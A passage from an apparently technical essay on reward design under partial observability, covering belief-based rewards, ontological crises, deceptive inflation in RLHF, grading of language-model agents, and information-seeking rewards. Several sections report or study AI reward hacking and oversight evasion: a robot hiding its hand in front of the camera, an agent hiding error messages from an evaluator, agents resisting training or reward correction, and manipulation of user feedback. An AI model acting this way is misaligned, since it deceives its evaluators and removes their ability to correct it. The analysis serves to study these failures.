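This solution depends on an accurate model. An agent that didn't know what tape does would reach a belief of 0.92 with the picture in place and be rewarded for it. Hibbard accepts that inaccurate models cause failures, but thinks many of these failures are much simpler than self-delusion. His example in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

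The reward function also has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. This is easy in a hand-written POMDP, because the designer has labelled the states. Learned models have no such labels, so one might represent 90% confidence in "diamond" as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). Both models make the same predictions, but a reward function that reads the first number would favour opposite behaviour in the two. If the agent anticipates that further training could change its model in this way, it may have a reason to prevent the training. Everitt and colleagues again propose an agent that ignores such changes when it plans.

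A belief also can't contain anything that the history doesn't reveal, so rewarding the agent's beliefs wouldn't help if it could never get a clear view of the goal area. Everitt and colleagues point out that rewarding the agent only for following a policy that completes the task would prevent the taping too, but a designer who could specify that policy wouldn't need a reward.

### Goals tied to a model that may be replaced

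A reward on the agent's inputs keeps its meaning when the agent learns a better model of the world, because an input such as a number on a wire is the same whatever the agent believes about physics. A reward on modelled states may lose its meaning, since the new model may not contain those states.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the resulting problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of states or entities in its model. If the agent replaces its ontology, the goal it had before may not be well defined in the new one, and the agent can't plan until it has resolved this.

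Suppose the agent that controls the lamp in the sealed room learns that bulbs burn out. Its old model had two states, "on" and "off". Its new model has four, because it records both the position of the switch and the condition of the bulb. "Switch closed, bulb working" clearly corresponds to "on", but it is unclear whether "switch closed, bulb burnt out" does too. The old model did not distinguish a closed switch from a lit room, so the designer never had to say which one mattered. If the agent carries the reward for "on" over to every state with a closed switch, it has no reason to change a burnt-out bulb, even though someone who wants to read in the room would want it to.

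de Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for such cases and evaluates several possible approaches on examples. One natural idea is to match each new state with the old state that behaves most like it. In the sealed room this doesn't settle the matter, because a dark room and a lit one look the same to an agent outside. A designer could avoid the crisis by forbidding the agent to change its ontology, but it could then never learn about burnt-out bulbs.

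A crisis can also be present from the beginning, if the designer and the agent have different models. John Wentworth describes this in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that what people value is a function of latent variables in their own models of the world, which they infer and don't observe directly. To give an agent a goal, a designer has to point to whatever corresponds to those variables in the agent's model, and there may be nothing that does. Someone might want a dead grandparent's ghost to be at peace, which makes sense in their model, but the agent's model might contain no ghosts. Hibbard had noticed a version of this problem. If the description in a utility function matches no structure in the learned model, the agent fails, or keeps searching its environment for something that fits.

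A predictive state representation has no variable called "diamond" for the designer to refer to, however well it predicts. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a model represents what the designer cares about in a form that a reward function can use.

### Who reads the state?

In a simulator, the reward function can look up where the diamond is. With a physical robot, somebody has to install a sensor, train a program to recognise success, or press the "reward button" that the IDEAL Course describes. The reward then depends on what the sensor, program or person can detect instead of on the state itself.

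Even a small error rate in a success detector can make most of a robot's rewards wrong. Suppose a robot that is just beginning to learn succeeds at 1% of its attempts, and a trained detector recognises every success but also accepts 2% of failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, the robot receives 100 rewards for successes and 198 for failures, so about two thirds of its rewards are mistakes. If the failures the detector accepts have something in common, the robot may learn to produce more of them.

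People can be fooled in the same way. *Learning from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Its human judges saw only a video, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Leon Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an agent's behaviour and the agent learns to do what they prefer. In their model, the agent sees the environment state but the evaluator sees only observations of it. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges the agent by its expected return under that belief. Training then favours the policy that looks best to the evaluator on average.

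Suppose an agent has to install a program. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. The agent can either work carefully, which succeeds 80% of the time and displays an error message if it fails, or run a quick command that succeeds 50% of the time and hides all error messages. The evaluator sees only the log and is 95% confident of success if the log contains no errors.

| Method | True average return | Chance of a clean log | Average return as judged |
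|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, errors shown | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
| Quick, errors hidden | 0.5 | 1 | 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 |

Training favours the quick method, which hides errors, although it is worse. This would still be true if the evaluator trusted clean logs less. If its confidence in a clean log is c, the careful method scores 0.8c and the quick one scores c, so the quick method scores higher for any c above zero. To favour the careful method, the evaluator would have to see that the quick method's command hides errors.

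Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent does better by making the evaluator overestimate it. The opposite mistake is overjustification, in which the agent gives up some true return to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. Suppose a quiet installation works 80% of the time, but the evaluator sees nothing and assumes a 50% chance. A version that fills the screen with proof has the same chance of working, but incurs a penalty of 0.1 for the clutter. Using it lowers the true return from 0.8 to 0.7 and raises the judged return from 0.5 to 0.7. Lang and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal for the evaluator's judgements but not for the true return must involve at least one of these two failures.

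A designer who knows how the evaluator forms beliefs can sometimes work out the evaluator's goal from the feedback. In the example, a log with an error gets 0, so failure is worth 0. A clean log gets 0.95 because the evaluator is 95% confident of success, so success must be worth 1. The designer can then reward actual success, if the training system has access to the state. In other cases, several different goals would have led to the same feedback, and even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs wouldn't be enough to identify the right one. Designers also rarely know the evaluator's confidence as an exact number.

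### Graders for language-model agents

When a language-model agent uses software, a grader can often check the environment state directly. For example, if the agent works on a copy of a shop's order system, a program can inspect the database after the agent finishes. The grader can instead read the transcript of what the agent did and wrote.

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) automatically builds 191 such environments, with about 7,000 tasks. It models the interaction between agent and environment as a POMDP. The agent receives only the results of its tool calls, while the grader has access to the underlying state. For each task, a language model writes a list of conditions that should hold at the end and a short program to test each one. The reward is the share of tests that pass.

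Song and colleagues object to an older practice of comparing the agent's tool calls with a reference list. Matching calls don't show that the task is complete, and an agent can often complete it by a different route. A state check accepts any route, but it can therefore miss mistakes made along the way. If the task is to cancel one order, an agent that cancels two still gets full marks unless a test covers the other order. An instruction to ask the customer before cancelling raises the same difficulty as "visit A, then B", since the final database may be identical whether the agent asked or not.

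The checks can also be wrong. In *EnvScaler*, language models test each environment with 100 tool calls and judge whether it behaved correctly, and the environment is kept if at least 85% of the calls pass. A kept environment may therefore have failed up to 15 of its calls, and the judge also makes mistakes. Song and colleagues report that stronger models consistently beat weaker ones, as evidence that the final checks are valid. This is reassuring, but stronger models would also win if the checks failed at random, as long as the checks weren't too noisy.

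In 2025, Yuxuan Zhu, Tengjun Jin and colleagues audited τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that compares the final database with the correct one, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. In many of these tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, so the correct database is the unchanged one. The grader read the database state accurately, but that state didn't record whether the agent had understood the request and refused it or had done nothing.

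A transcript would show the difference, but graders that read transcripts more often mistake failures for successes. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), Xing Han Lù, Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the verdicts of twelve language-model judges with expert labels for 1,302 runs by agents that use websites. Every judge had a precision below 70%, meaning that over 30% of the runs it marked as successful were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of about 84%, but they missed about 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. Some of those rules compare the agent's answer with a fixed text instead of inspecting a state, so this isn't purely a comparison between graders that read transcripts and graders that inspect states.

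In training, a state check that rejects good work slows learning and may push the agent towards the one solution its programmer had in mind. A transcript judge that accepts bad work trains the agent to produce bad work that looks good, as in the example of the hidden error messages. The agent writes part of the transcript itself, so it can report that it has cancelled an order when it hasn't. Faking a row in a database is much harder if the agent can change the database only through the proper tools. State checks therefore seem the better basis for a training reward when there is a state to read, with a transcript judge added for requirements such as asking permission.

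### Rewards from measured signals

No database records the state of most of the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) propose that agents should learn from "grounded" rewards, which are signals from the environment that measure the consequences of the agent's actions. Their examples include heart rate, exam results, costs and carbon dioxide levels. They contrast these with ratings from a person who judges an agent's proposal before anyone has tried it. Such a person can't reward an idea whose value they don't recognise. People can still give grounded feedback, for instance by eating a cake and saying how it tasted.

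Silver and Sutton want the reward signal to be able to change over time. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could select and combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later feedback could adjust the combination. They expect that people could gradually correct a badly chosen reward when they see it causing concern.

Measured signals improve on a rater's guess because they depend on what actually happened. But a step count is still an input to the agent, and it goes up whether the user walks more or somebody straps the counter to a dog. For a capable agent, "the user is fit" and "the counter is high" are competing hypotheses about what is rewarded, like the two about the magic box, and grounding the reward in measurements doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer the first.

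Steven Byrnes (2025) argues more broadly in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* that an agent which became very capable by maximising such signals would care about people only as far as doing so raised its reward. He adds that user feedback wouldn't solve this, because the agent could raise its ratings by manipulating the user, and that the agent would have a motive to stop people from changing its reward function.

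Whether Silver and Sutton's gradual correction works depends on how the agent plans. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, the agent that anticipated changes to its reward function avoided the user, while the agent that ignored such changes let the user correct it. Gradual correction needs the second kind of agent, and a grounded reward doesn't by itself produce one.

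## Actions taken in order to perceive

Some actions are useful mainly for what the agent learns from them. Listening in the tiger problem changes nothing behind the doors and has a reward of −1, but a good agent listens several times before it opens one. A POMDP needs no special reward for listening, because a planner can work out that hearing a sound will help it choose a door. A reward on states works poorly when the agent's whole task is to find something out and it never has to act on the answer.

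### What a sound is worth

In one version of the tiger problem, the run ends once the agent opens a door, and rewards are not discounted. The reward is −1 for listening, 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. At the start, the agent gives each side a probability of 0.5, so opening either door has an expected reward of −45. After it hears one sound from the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −6.5. Listening once therefore loses 1 point but raises the expected reward for opening a door by 38.5 points.

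The second sound also comes from the left with probability 0.745, which raises the belief to 0.97 and the value of opening the right-hand door to about +6.7. With probability 0.255 it comes from the right, which returns the belief to 0.5 and the value of opening a door to −45. Weighted by probability, these values average −6.5, the same as the value of opening before the second sound. An agent that had to open a door straight afterwards would gain nothing by listening again, because the right-hand door would be at least as good as the other whatever it heard. The second sound has value only because the agent can keep listening if the two sounds disagree.

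A good policy is therefore to listen until one side is ahead by a certain number of sounds. The table gives the results for different leads.

| Open a door when one side leads by | Chance of the safe door | Average number of sounds | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | +4.2 |

A lead of 3 is best. Waiting for a lead of 4 takes about one and a half more sounds and adds only half a point to the expected reward for opening.

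Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, simulated this version of the problem. A planner that looked six steps ahead chose the safe door 99.5% of the time and averaged +5.15. A planner that looked one step ahead chose it 84.6% of the time and averaged −7.98. These results fit the rows for leads of 3 and 1, respectively. After the first sound, the one-step planner calculates that hearing another would lose it a point and leave the value of opening a door unchanged, so it opens one.

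*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) builds on a definition by the decision theorist Ronald Howard. The value of information is the difference in expected return between the best policy and one that assumes the agent can never update its beliefs. Under the second policy, the agent expects listening to reduce its reward without any benefit, so it opens a door at once, for an expected return of −45. The value of information here is about 50 points. It can never be negative, because an agent that plans optimally can always ignore what it hears.

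The shape of the value function gives the same result. For a fixed plan, the expected return is a linear function of the belief, as the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents explains. If the agent picks the best plan for each belief, its value function is the upper edge of these lines, which is convex. If the agent has to open a door now, the edge is a V with its lowest point at a belief of 0.5. The first sound moves the agent from the bottom of the V to a point partway up one of the arms, so its expected return rises. The second sound moves it up or down the same arm, so the expected return, averaged over the possible sounds, doesn't change.

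Some planning shortcuts ignore the value of gathering information. Wei describes a common one, QMDP, which assumes that the agent will know the state from the next step onwards. Suppose the tiger problem also had a "wait" action with no penalty. An agent using QMDP would wait forever and never listen, because the planner would always assume that the tiger's position will be known after one more step. The reward function would be correct, and the failure would come entirely from the planner.

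### Tasks in which knowing is the aim

*Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) describes surveillance robots and camera networks that only have to establish what is going on, because a human operator decides what to do about it. The operator's decision lies outside the model, so the planner can't derive the value of information from it.

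Suppose a robot has to find out which of two doors a tiger is behind, and will never open either. The designer could give it a reward of x for listening when the tiger is on the left and y when it is on the right. If the robot's belief in "left" is b, its expected reward for listening is bx + (1 − b)y. A sound may raise or lower b, but on average b stays the same, and listening doesn't move the tiger. The robot therefore expects the same total reward whether its microphone works perfectly or is unplugged. Raising both x and y would make it listen more, but it would keep listening long after it was certain.

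Rewarding the right observation doesn't solve this either. Such a reward is easy to recast as a reward on states, as *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) notes, but an agent can know where something is without seeing it. In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues give the example of an agent that has searched every location but one for a hidden object and so knows the object is in the last. A designer could put the whole search history into the state and reward that, but the number of states would grow enormously.

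Araya-López and colleagues also mention the objection that information is always a means to something else, so a designer who wants certainty for its own sake has left out part of the problem. This objection is often fair. A doctor, for example, wants a diagnosis in order to choose a treatment, and a POMDP can include the treatment. Araya-López and colleagues reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, particularly in surveillance or exploration, where nobody knows what will turn up. A designer can't list rewards for responding to discoveries that nobody has imagined.

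### Paying for certainty, or for correct predictions

Their solution, from 2010, is the ρ-POMDP. It keeps the states, actions and observations of a POMDP but replaces R(s, a) with a reward ρ(b, a) on the agent's belief state. A common choice uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all states are equally likely and zero when the agent is sure. With two states and logarithms to base 2, the reward is

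ρ(b) = 1 − entropy(b) = 1 + b log₂ b + (1 − b) log₂(1 − b)

Entropy starts at 1 bit in the tiger problem and falls to 0.61 after one sound, so the reward rises from 0 to 0.39.

The POMDP with information rewards, or POMDP-IR, keeps the reward on states and adds prediction actions instead. Satsangi's co-author Matthijs Spaan had proposed it with other colleagues. At every step, the agent takes a normal action, such as listening, and also a prediction action, such as declaring "left". The prediction affects neither the state nor the observations, and it earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. This is an ordinary reward on the state and the action, but an agent can earn it reliably only by finding out where the tiger is.

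| What the agent has heard | Belief in the likelier side | Value of opening a door | Reward on the belief | Expected reward for a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | −45 | 0 | 0.5 |
| one sound | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| two matching sounds | 0.97 | +6.7 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The two rewards can lead to different decisions about whether to keep listening. After the first sound, a second one reduces the entropy from 0.61 to 0.40 on average, so the reward on beliefs gives an immediate incentive to listen again. The average chance of a correct prediction stays at 0.85, for the same reason that the value of opening a door stayed at −6.5. The designer still has to decide which kind of certainty to reward.

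The ρ-POMDP also makes planning harder, because many planners store the value function as a finite set of straight lines and entropy is a curve. Araya-López and colleagues prove that the value function stays convex if ρ is convex, so a planner can replace the curve with a set of tangents. They also prove a bound on the resulting error, which shrinks as the designer uses more tangents. Proving the bound required care because the entropy curve becomes infinitely steep as a belief approaches certainty.

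These tangents are equivalent to prediction actions. Satsangi and colleagues give an example with two states and tangents at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7. They turn each tangent into a prediction that earns a reward of about −0.35 if it is right and −1.21 if it is wrong, which are roughly the natural logarithms of 0.7 and 0.3. Predicting "left" here is like declaring 70% confidence in "left", and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the true state. If the agent could declare any confidence, its best choice would be its actual belief, and its expected reward would be exactly the negative entropy of that belief.

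Satsangi and colleagues prove this connection in general. For any ρ-POMDP whose reward is the maximum of a finite set of linear functions, and any policy for it, they construct a POMDP-IR and a policy with the same value at every belief. They also show how to convert a POMDP-IR and its policy into a ρ-POMDP and a policy with the same value, if the agent always makes the prediction with the highest expected reward. Neither conversion makes the problem much bigger.

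Veiga and Renoux (2023), in *From Reactive to Active Sensing*, a survey of the field, write that traditional Markov models can't reward an agent for its knowledge. Given the equivalence, this is true of a state-based reward only if all the actions are physical ones, such as listening and moving. If the designer adds predictions to the actions, a state-based reward can reward the agent according to any finite set of linear functions of its belief, and can approximate entropy as closely as the designer likes. As with "visit A, then B", whether a reward can express the goal depends on what the designer includes in the model.

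The equivalence assumes that the agent's model is correct. An agent that overestimates its hearing, like the one that was 97% sure after two matching sounds but right only 78% of the time, is rewarded for its belief as if the 97% were justified. If someone scores its predictions against the real state, it earns 0.78 on average instead of the 0.97 it expected, which reveals the error. But this requires someone who knows the state, and a surveillance system is most useful when nobody does.

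A reward for certainty can also encourage unwanted behavior if the agent can change the world. A guard robot rewarded for knowing where everyone is could follow people around or lock them in a room. Satsangi and colleagues avoid this problem in their main model because switching cameras on and off doesn't move anybody, though they explain how to extend the model to sensors that change the state. The designer of a mobile robot would have to add a separate penalty for locking doors.

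### Choosing between sensors

Most agents that look for something have more than one place to look. In the problem Satsangi and colleagues study, a system can process video from only a few of its cameras at a time, for instance because recognising people in high-resolution video takes a lot of computation. If it has 20 cameras and can use 5, it has 15,504 combinations to choose from at every step.

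The planner chooses cameras one at a time, always adding the one that most improves the expected value. Choosing 5 of 20 cameras this way takes 90 comparisons. The method's error is guaranteed to stay within a bound if each additional camera adds less value the more cameras are already on, and if some further conditions hold. On data from a camera network in a shopping mall, it performed nearly as well as existing planners while using a fraction of the computation, and better than a method that considered only the next step. Looking one step ahead is usually enough when nothing moves, but people in a mall move around, and choosing the best camera for now may leave the system unable to follow them later.

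### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on free energy, a measure of how badly a model fits what an agent observes. The designer doesn't write a reward function. Instead, the designer writes a probability distribution P̃(o) that gives high probability to the observations the agent should prefer. The agent then chooses actions with the lowest expected free energy, which in its most common form is

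expected free energy = −(average of ln P̃(o)) − (expected information gain)

The information gain is the distance between the agent's beliefs about the state before and after an observation. The first term favours preferred observations, and the second favours actions that teach the agent something.

Active inference falls between the two kinds of model. Its preferences apply to the agent's inputs, and ln P̃(o) works like the valence of an observation. But the agent also has a model with hidden states, and the information term measures what the agent learns about them.

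Cooper and Velasquez prove that this is equivalent to a ρ-POMDP, at least for problems in which the agent gathers information and then commits to a final choice. They use the ordinary rewards in place of ln P̃(o). Minimising the expected free energy over a fixed number of steps then gives the same policy as adding the information gain to the reward with a weight of 1. The information gain must be measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). The first sound in the tiger problem provides 0.27 nats, so listening has an immediate value of −1 + 0.27 = −0.73. The result also holds for agents that move between observations, as long as looking and moving don't change the hidden part of the state, so it covers a medical scan but not a biopsy, which removes some of the tissue it tests.

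### Where the information term comes from

Researchers disagree about whether the information-gain term follows from a more basic principle. In perception, the free energy of a belief Q is the average of ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s), for an observation o the agent has already received. To plan, the agent has to average over observations it hasn't received yet. The natural way is to use, for each possible observation, the belief the agent would hold after receiving it. If the preferences are only about observations, the information-gain term then cancels, leaving only the average of −ln P̃(o). Expected free energy instead uses the belief from before the observation, and this substitution adds the information-gain term.

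According to Cooper and Velasquez, Millidge and colleagues showed that simply extending free energy into the future doesn't produce exploration, and proposed the free energy of the expected future instead. Wei writes that the original 2015 case for expected free energy was an intuitive argument that agents which minimise free energy should choose actions that minimise its expected value. A later derivation from physics assumes that the agent's future actions and observations have matching entropy, and Wei considers it an open question whether real environments satisfy this assumption.

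Wei therefore takes the formula as given and compares its policy with the best policy for the reward. The usual version plans a fixed sequence of actions, as if the agent wouldn't update its beliefs along the way, so it misses the value of information. The information term makes up for some of this. Wei proves an upper limit on the return such an agent loses, which is lower than the limit for a planner that also ignores belief updates but lacks the information term.

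The theorem compares upper limits on loss, so it doesn't guarantee that the actual loss is smaller. It also assumes that the agents gain at least 2 nats of information at every step. The tiger problem starts with only 0.69 nats of uncertainty, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Wei calls the assumptions conservative, and the general explanation is plausible without them.

In a newer version of active inference, which Cooper and Velasquez use, the agent plans for its own later beliefs. Its plan then already includes the value of information, so the extra information term counts that value twice. Wei points out that the agent may be distracted into learning things that don't help it. With a long enough horizon, a planner that considers only reward is optimal by definition, so an information bonus can at best leave its return unchanged.

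Cooper and Velasquez's derivation fixes the information weight at 1, which they present as a way to avoid tuning. The designer still chooses the scale of the rewards, so the tuning moves from the weight to the rewards. Dividing every reward in the tiger problem by 100 leaves the ranking of policies by reward unchanged, but an agent with an information weight of 1 then waits for a lead of 4 instead of 3, and its average return on the original scale falls from 5.2 to 4.2. In general, as Wei points out, multiplying the log-preferences by λ is equivalent to giving information a weight of 1/λ.

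### What the information bonus does in practice

In the tiger problem, with a six-step horizon, Cooper and Velasquez's agent, which receives a bonus for information, did no better than a planner that considered only reward. It did better in problems with several ways to look and a short horizon. In one, the agent must find a target on a 64-cell grid by choosing among noisy scans. With both planners looking two steps ahead, the agent with the bonus found the target 66.5% of the time, and the reward-only planner found it 2.5% of the time. A single scan of a large grid hardly changes the best final guess, so a reward-only planner with a short horizon assigns it no value. The bonus is largest for the scan that narrows down the possibilities most.

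In the RockSample test, an agent explores a grid with rocks of unknown quality. It can check a rock from a distance before deciding whether to collect it. With 8 rocks, the average reward was 19.57 with the bonus and 11.75 without it. A weight of 5 raised the average slightly, to 20.82. With 11 rocks on a larger grid, the bonus made no difference, which Cooper and Velasquez attribute to a horizon too short for the problem.

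Cooper and Velasquez's inspection task is their closest to a practical use. A simulated robot moves between machine components, tests them and declares each one sound or faulty. With 8 components, the information bonus raised the share of correct verdicts from 73.0% to 87.9% but lowered the average reward from −17.85 to −20.60. The planners with and without the bonus both missed almost no faults, about 0.07 and 0.08 per run. The gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, which carried a penalty of 5 points each, compared with 50 for a missed fault. Cooper and Velasquez call this the best trade-off between reward and accuracy. But the planner without the bonus did better on the reward the designer wrote, because it accepted some false alarms when more tests were expected to lower the reward further. A designer who cares about accuracy should change the penalties instead of relying on an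 information bonus to correct them.

There is good evidence that a bonus for information can replace some of the planning an agent lacks the resources to do. The evidence doesn't show that the bonus should have a weight of 1, since agents earned more reward with a different weight on several of these tasks.

### Looking without a list of states

An agent can calculate the value of listening from predictions about its own inputs alone, without hidden states. In the tiger problem, the PSR and the POMDP give the same expected reward for opening a door, both before and after each sound, so the PSR agent has the same reason to listen as the POMDP agent.

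In 2001, the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë based a theory of perception on such predictions. They called the regular ways in which sensations change with movement sensorimotor contingencies. According to *Grounding Perception* (2018), the theory defines perception as "the mastering of sensorimotor contingencies" and requires no prior knowledge of the external environment. For example, perceiving by touch that a cup has a handle means knowing that a finger will meet resistance if it moves one way and slip through a gap if it moves another. *Grounding Perception* argues that robotics needs a middle course between programming human intuitions about perception into a robot and having the robot learn a task without considering how it perceives.

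A PSR is a list of predictions, while the theory of sensorimotor contingencies emphasizes a skill, which includes knowing which movement to make next. But an agent with accurate predictions can use them to choose its movements, so a PSR can serve as a rough formal version of the theory.

Interactionist agents that learn to anticipate results, like those in *Autonomous object modeling based on affordances*, touch things because of the valences of what may follow. Suppose moving forward has a valence of 5, bumping into a wall −10, touching the space ahead −1, and turning away 0. Let p be the probability of a wall ahead. Moving without touching first has an expected valence of 5 − 15p. Touching first, then moving if there is no wall and turning away if there is, has an expected valence of 4 − 5p. Touching first is therefore best if p is between 10% and 80%. The agent should move without checking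 if p is lower, and turn away without checking if p is higher.

So touching can be worthwhile even though it has a negative valence, and the designer never has to label it as perception. The same reasoning applies to listening in the tiger problem, except that a POMDP agent computes p from a belief about the state, whereas an interactionist agent has to estimate it from what has followed similar sequences of interactions before.

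Georgeon, Wolf and Gay claimed in *An Enactive Approach to Autonomous Agent and Robot Learning* (2013) that their learning algorithm allowed an agent to develop active perception as it mastered its sensorimotor contingencies. The agent used their enactive Markov decision process and had interactional motivation, with no reward for gaining information.

An agent may touch a wall repeatedly without doing so in order to perceive. If turning had a valence of −3 instead of 0, an agent that simply chose the action with the least negative valence might keep touching the same wall, and an observer could mistake this for careful inspection. An agent that touches in order to perceive should touch more often when it is uncertain, and its next action should depend on what it felt. Another test is to replace the results of touching with random ones. Touching would then still have a negative valence but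 provide no information, so an agent that had been using it to perceive should gradually stop. A further test is to give the same inputs to an ordinary reinforcement learner with some memory. If it also learned to touch first, the behaviour would be real but not specific to the enactive model.

Rafiee and Sutton contrast enactive views with the classical picture of perception as a passive process, in which the brain receives input, processes it and issues commands. This is a fair criticism of a robot that runs every camera image through a fixed recognition program and never moves to get a better view, but it doesn't apply to a POMDP agent that gives up reward to listen. That agent, however, knows from the start how reliable its hearing is, because the designer has supplied the observation function O. Without O or something equivalent, an agent can't calculate which observation would be most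 informative, and it has to use some of its actions to learn how informative its senses are.

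## Learning by acting in embodied agents

An agent without transition or observation probabilities can still record what it did and what followed. Interactionist agents build all their knowledge from this record. Georgeon's group has used several versions of a method in which the agent stores sequences of interactions and recalls them when a similar situation seems to recur. In *An Algorithm for Self-Motivated Hierarchical Sequence Learning*, the agent learns a hierarchy of behaviours, guided only by the values that the designer assigned to the simplest ones.

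### Learning what follows what

The method in the IDEAL Course's *Learning regularities of interaction* starts with composite interactions, each a pair of primitive interactions that the agent has enacted in sequence. When the agent enacts the first interaction of a pair again, it recalls the pair and can expect the second to follow.

The IDEAL Course's *Algorithm for learning regularities of interaction* includes an environment simple enough to trace by hand. The agent has two actions, A and B. The result is good if the action differs from the previous one and bad if it is the same. A+ denotes action A with a good result and A− denotes A with a bad one, and likewise for B. Good results have a valence of +1 and bad ones −1, so the agent should alternate between A and B.

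Each pair has a weight, which is the number of times it has occurred. For each action, the agent computes a "proclivity" from the pairs it has just recalled:

proclivity(action) = Σ weight(pair) × valence(second half)

The sum covers the recalled pairs whose second half uses that action. The agent takes the action with the highest proclivity unless that proclivity is negative, in which case it tries another action. Suppose that the agent takes A whenever it recalls nothing and that its first action counts as a change.

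| Step | Pairs recalled | Proclivity | What happens | Pair stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | A+ | none |
| 2 | none | – | A− | A+, A− |
| 3 | none | – | A− | A−, A− |
| 4 | A−, A− | A: −1 | B+ | A−, B+ |
| 5 | none | – | A+ | B+, A+ |
| 6 | A+, A− | A: −1 | B+ | A+, B+ |
| 7 | B+, A+ | A: +1 | A+ | B+, A+ (weight now 2) |
| 8 | A+, A− and A+, B+ | A: −1, B: +1 | B+ | A+, B+ (weight now 2) |

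From step 4 onwards, the agent gets only good results, although the result at step 5 is luck, since the agent took A by default. By step 7 it has a stored reason for each choice, and it alternates forever.

Because proclivity is a sum, it mixes how good an action is with how often the agent has tried it. If A has brought +1 ten times in some situation and B has brought +5 once, A's proclivity is 10 and B's is 5, so the agent sticks with A. In *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Rafik Hadfi instead multiplies the valence by the interaction's probability, which removes this bias towards habit. The sum does help an agent that keeps failing, because each failure lowers the action's proclivity until the agent tries something else.

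### Choosing a whole sequence

Pairs of primitive interactions aren't enough if the agent has to accept a bad result now to get a good one later. The IDEAL Course's *Architecture of a recursive self-programming agent* uses such an environment. The result is good only if the action repeats the previous one and differs from the one before that. The agent does best with the sequence A, A, B, B and so on, which gives a good result every second step. After a good result, either action gives a bad one, so an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to switch.

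The agent therefore has to treat a sequence as a single choice. Each decision goes through six phases:

1. **Activate.** The agent recalls every composite interaction whose first half matches its current context.
2. **Propose.** Each recalled interaction proposes its second half, which may itself be a sequence.
3. **Select.** The agent picks the proposal with the highest proclivity. The valence of a sequence is the sum of the valences in it.
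4. **Enact.** The agent carries out the sequence one action at a time. If a result differs from the expected one, it stops there.
5. **Learn.** The agent stores, or adds weight to, the pair formed by its last two enacted interactions. It also stores the last three, grouped in both possible ways, so that it can later recall two of them as a unit.
6. **Update the context.** The new context contains what the agent has just enacted and, if that was a sequence, its second half.

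The IDEAL Course's *Behavioral analysis of a self-programming agent* prints a complete run, with decisions numbered from 0. At decision 22, the agent completes the sequence A−, A+. The proposals for the next decision are:

| Proposal | Where it comes from | Proclivity |
|---|---|---|
| the sequence B−, B+ | it once followed A+ | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| A | A− once followed A+, and once followed the sequence A−, A+ | −1 − 1 = −2 |
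| B | B− once followed A+, and once followed the sequence A−, A+ | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| the sequence A−, A− | it once followed A+ | 1 × (−2) = −2 |

A and B look equally bad as single actions, but B is the best choice as the start of the sequence B−, B+, because the good result cancels the bad one. The agent selects that sequence, and both results are as expected. Next it selects A−, A+ for the same reason, and from then on it alternates between the two sequences. Georgeon and Sakellariou call this ability hedonistic temperance, which also includes turning down a pleasant interaction that leads to worse ones.

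Earlier in the run, the agent often failed to complete the sequences it tried. At decision 8 it tried A+, A− but stopped after a bad result on the first action. The IDEAL Course's *The construction of reality in the developmental agent* explains that the agent records such a failure as another possible result of the same attempt, and counts it when it next considers trying the sequence.

The agent took 24 single actions to settle into the pattern, and by then it had stored 54 composite interactions. A learner that already knew to remember its last two actions would have a much easier task. It would face an MDP with four states and two actions, and could try all eight state-action pairs within ten actions. Georgeon and Sakellariou argue for their method on the grounds that the agent finds the beginning and end of a useful episode by itself, so nobody has to tell it how far back to look. This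 is an advantage over a fixed window of recent inputs, but recurrent networks don't need to know the length in advance either.

The 54 sequences also take up memory. According to the IDEAL Course's *Exploiting regularities through self-programming*, the agent stops learning only when it runs out of memory. The course suggests that the agent could forget sequences it hasn't used for a while, but leaves this out for simplicity.

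### Schemas with separate percepts

The computer scientist Gary Drescher had turned Piaget's ideas into a learning program by 1991. Its unit is the schema, which has a context, an action and a result. In a schema for grasping, for example, the context is seeing the hand next to a cup, the action is closing the hand, and the result is feeling contact. Contexts and results are made of percepts, while actions are a separate kind of element. Guillermin and Georgeon object to triples of this sort because the percepts are ready-made.

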